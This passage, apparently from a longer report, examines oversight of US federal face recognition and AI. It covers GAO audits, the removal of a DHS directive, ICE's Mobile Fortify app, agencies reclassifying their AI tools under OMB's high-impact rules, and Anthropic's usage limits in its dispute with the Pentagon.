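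At one of the other 13 agencies, officials had to work from memory. Another told GAO that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. Its first answer may have been honest, but an agency can't enforce a limit on searches it doesn't know about.

GAO asked each of the 13 agencies to track the outside face recognition systems and then assess their risks. By March 2026 the agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations. Postal inspectors, for example, must now record the name of the system, the date and a case number. GAO closed another four because the agencies had stopped using outside systems or had no plans to use them. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service told GAO that they had not used one since December 2022, when a director began to approve or deny each request.

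That resembles the fall in the FBI's searches for Americans after Congress required approval in advance. But GAO relied on what officials told it, and a tracking system contains only what staff enter. The Capitol Police's system had no record of outside searches, either because officers ran none or because they didn't record the ones they ran.

Four of the five open recommendations belong to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The Justice Department issued an interim policy in December 2023 that requires its agencies to track face recognition. It then put the final policy on hold, and both agencies stopped or delayed writing their own. Nearly five years after GAO's report, the DEA still had no tracking system.

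### Searches before training

GAO then looked at seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments that used face recognition services from companies and nonprofits. All seven began without requiring any training. Six of them ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), and the seventh had no data. By April 2023, two agencies required training, two still used the services without requiring it, and three had stopped using them, according to GAO testimony.

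The 60,000 searches broke no training rule because none existed. The FBI's case is worse. Its officials told the bureau's own AI Ethics Council and privacy unit, which were reviewing Clearview AI, that certain staff had to take training before using it. In practice the bureau only recommended training, and 10 of the 196 people who had used the service had completed face recognition training.

Most of this improved after GAO published its report. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. ICE's investigators now get a Clearview account only after training, and the agency checks the account list every year, so compliance no longer depends on each investigator remembering the rule. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) let its two services expire and told staff to stop using them. The departments have carried out seven of the ten recommendations. The three that GAO still lists as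 open all concern privacy requirements, and the Justice Department has given no date for carrying out the two addressed to it.

GAO cannot order an agency to act, so this is a fairly good record. But its two reviews covered whether agencies had rules, training and tracking. Like San Francisco's auditors, GAO did not examine whether officers had run particular searches for proper reasons.

### A directive that disappeared

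The Department of Homeland Security adopted Directive 026-11 in September 2023. It banned the use of face recognition for indiscriminate or wide-scale monitoring, or to target people for exercising their constitutional rights. It also barred officers from using a match as the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes most immigration arrests. This last rule resembles the "only a lead" policies in many police departments.

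In January 2025 the department published a report on how it was carrying out the directive, including accuracy rates for its programs, according to ID Tech's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). The directive was still on the department's website on February 14. The department removed it shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, and the page is now labeled "archived content".

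Homeland Security's directive had been public for about 17 months when it was taken off the website. That didn't repeal it, and the tracking project classes the removal as a change in practice. But WIRED later reported that the department had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled its centralized privacy reviews. Homeland Security could withdraw its rule without a vote or a hearing, whereas San Francisco's police needed a citywide vote to loosen their ordinance.

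### Face scans on the street

ICE officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025. An officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP, whose software compares it with government records. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the software checks the prints. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

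An internal privacy document that 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained through a records request states that people cannot decline a scan. It also states that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens and those that match nobody, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The same timeline cites WIRED's figure of 100,000 uses by February 2026, which doesn't show how many scans led to a detention or how many matches were wrong.

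The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app's output as "possible matches". But in a November 2025 letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, a coalition objected that ICE agents could apparently treat a match as settling someone's immigration status "even in the face of contrary evidence". A June 2026 report argued that officers could set aside a birth certificate when the app indicated otherwise, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

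These accounts come from critics and describe what ICE allows its officers to do, not how often they do it. If the accounts are accurate, an officer who detained someone based on a match alone would violate the 2023 directive, provided it still applies. The department took the directive down without explanation, which left officers and the people they scan unsure whether there was a rule.

The department has said little publicly to defend the app. In October 2025 it told 404 Media that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP had already confirmed that its agents were using the app. Three months later the department listed the app in its public inventory and gave a reasonable purpose for it, which was to confirm identities in the field when officers have little information and must consult several separate systems.

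The department plans to give local police face recognition tools, which could reach more than 1,000 state and local agencies that help with immigration enforcement, according to the tracking project. In June 2026, it was unclear whether anyone could audit the data or challenge a wrong match.

### Who can inspect and who can sue

Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify. In July 2026 Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held an unofficial "shadow hearing" on the agency's technology, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026). *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) draws on a submission to the United Nations' expert on racism, in which advocates argue that the technology exposes Black migrants to more surveillance and misidentification. None of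 these efforts could force the department to hand over a log.

The department's inspector general can examine its records. Inspector General Cuffari (2026) wrote in a letter to two senators that on February 4 his office had announced an audit of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric data. The audit will measure these practices against "law, regulation, and Departmental policy". New York's inspector general could not audit vague policies, and Cuffari's office may have similar difficulty with a policy the department has taken down.

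The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, would be another natural reviewer, but the Trump administration has left it "virtually incapacitated", according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*.

Some city ordinances let residents sue a department that breaks them, but a department's internal directive generally does not, so people who object to the scans have to sue under another law. Illinois and Chicago sued Homeland Security in January 2026 over a large immigration operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has a section on what they call the "Biometric Scanning Policy". They argued that the agencies had exceeded their legal powers and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

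*State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) records months of dispute over whether the case should proceed and what evidence the plaintiffs could collect. In October the judge, Sara Ellis, blocked a subpoena that they had sent to an immigrant rights group. Around the start of December, she dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not shown standing to sue, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). They have until February 1 to refile. Neither ground for dismissal settles whether the scans were lawful.

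A lawsuit can still reveal records that the government would not publish. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine showing that ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's border screening.

Outsiders know much less about federal scans than about city plate searches, which they can trace through other agencies' logs. Mobile Fortify sends its pictures only to federal systems, so no city has a copy of the log. Even GAO's 2021 report omits some details about which face recognition systems agencies owned and used, because the agencies considered those details sensitive.

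### The budget office's rules for "high-impact" AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which is broader than any city's ordinance because it covers all kinds of AI. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For these, an agency has to:

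- test the system before using it and assess its likely impact
- monitor it for harm and train the people who operate it
- build in a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- give affected people a way to appeal, and users a way to send feedback

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or "safely discontinue" the use.

Agencies can avoid the required practices in several ways, and in each case the agency makes the decision about its own system. The memo presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular one isn't. A pilot that is limited in scale and duration is exempt, although the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

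In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but then determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 46 included ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, which are not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. That fits the wording of the memo, but an officer also needs an address to make an arrest. The department had done something similar under President Biden's version of the rules. It first put a third of its 2024 uses in the stricter categories and ended with 20 percent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

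Mobile Fortify stayed in the high-impact group. Its entry that January listed testing, the impact assessment, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as in progress, eight months after officers started using the app. This wasn't yet a violation because the deadline was two months away. The entry also shows how responsibility can become unclear when agencies share a system. ICE stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the AI models behind the app, because CBP owns them.

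The department next updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It generally filled in the missing safeguards for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it also changed the status of several tools.

| Tool | Change between January and July 2026 | Reason the department gave |
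|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travelers | No longer high-impact, and safeguard details deleted | None |
| A visa database with face recognition | No longer high-impact | Its output is not a principal basis for any decision |
| ICE's license plate capture tool | Moved back to a pilot, and safeguard entries deleted | None |
| An airport security agency's screening tool | Raised to high-impact, and safeguard details added | None |

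ICE's plate tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE may really have scaled it back, but the change also moved the tool into an exempt category just after the requirements took effect. Boston's housing clerks used an emergency exception in a similar way, but outsiders can't tell from the inventory whether ICE did the same.

Some of the changes may mean that the memo worked. The department retired three high-impact tools between January and July, including the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely a person was to evade immigration officers. Having to test and justify an old tool gives an agency good reason to drop it. FedScoop reported no official explanation, though, and a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped.

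The missing months are harder to excuse. The memo required agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet its requirements by April 3, but the public could not learn that day which tools Homeland Security had brought into compliance and which it had shut off. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been running for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. The Justice Department also had not finished required assessments as the deadline approached, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

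An agency that classifies and assesses its own tools and writes the public record can comply by changing the record. The inventory is still useful, because reporters could compare the January and July versions line by line, but nobody outside the department has to confirm that an entry is true.

### Limits set by the supplier

A company can also restrict what the government does with its product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, allowed the Pentagon to use Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not have a say over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without human control, and that surveillance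 law had not kept up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy. In late February the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, and Flock's chief executive made a similar one about police. But someone has to enforce legal limits, and military uses are even harder for outsiders to inspect than face scans.

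Anthropic also had limited knowledge of how the military used Claude. During the war with Iran that began on February 28, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

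If a person did decide, the strike may not have fallen under either of Anthropic's exceptions, but the company couldn't verify that itself. It knows what its contract permits and can train a model to refuse some requests. But when the model runs inside another company's software on a military network, the supplier may never see what users ask it. A request to summarize reports about a building can also look the same whether the user means to protect the building or bomb it.

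Flock at least has a log of every license plate search. A supplier without a log has to trust what the customer says about its use of the product or stop selling to it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could then buy a model from a company that accepted them.
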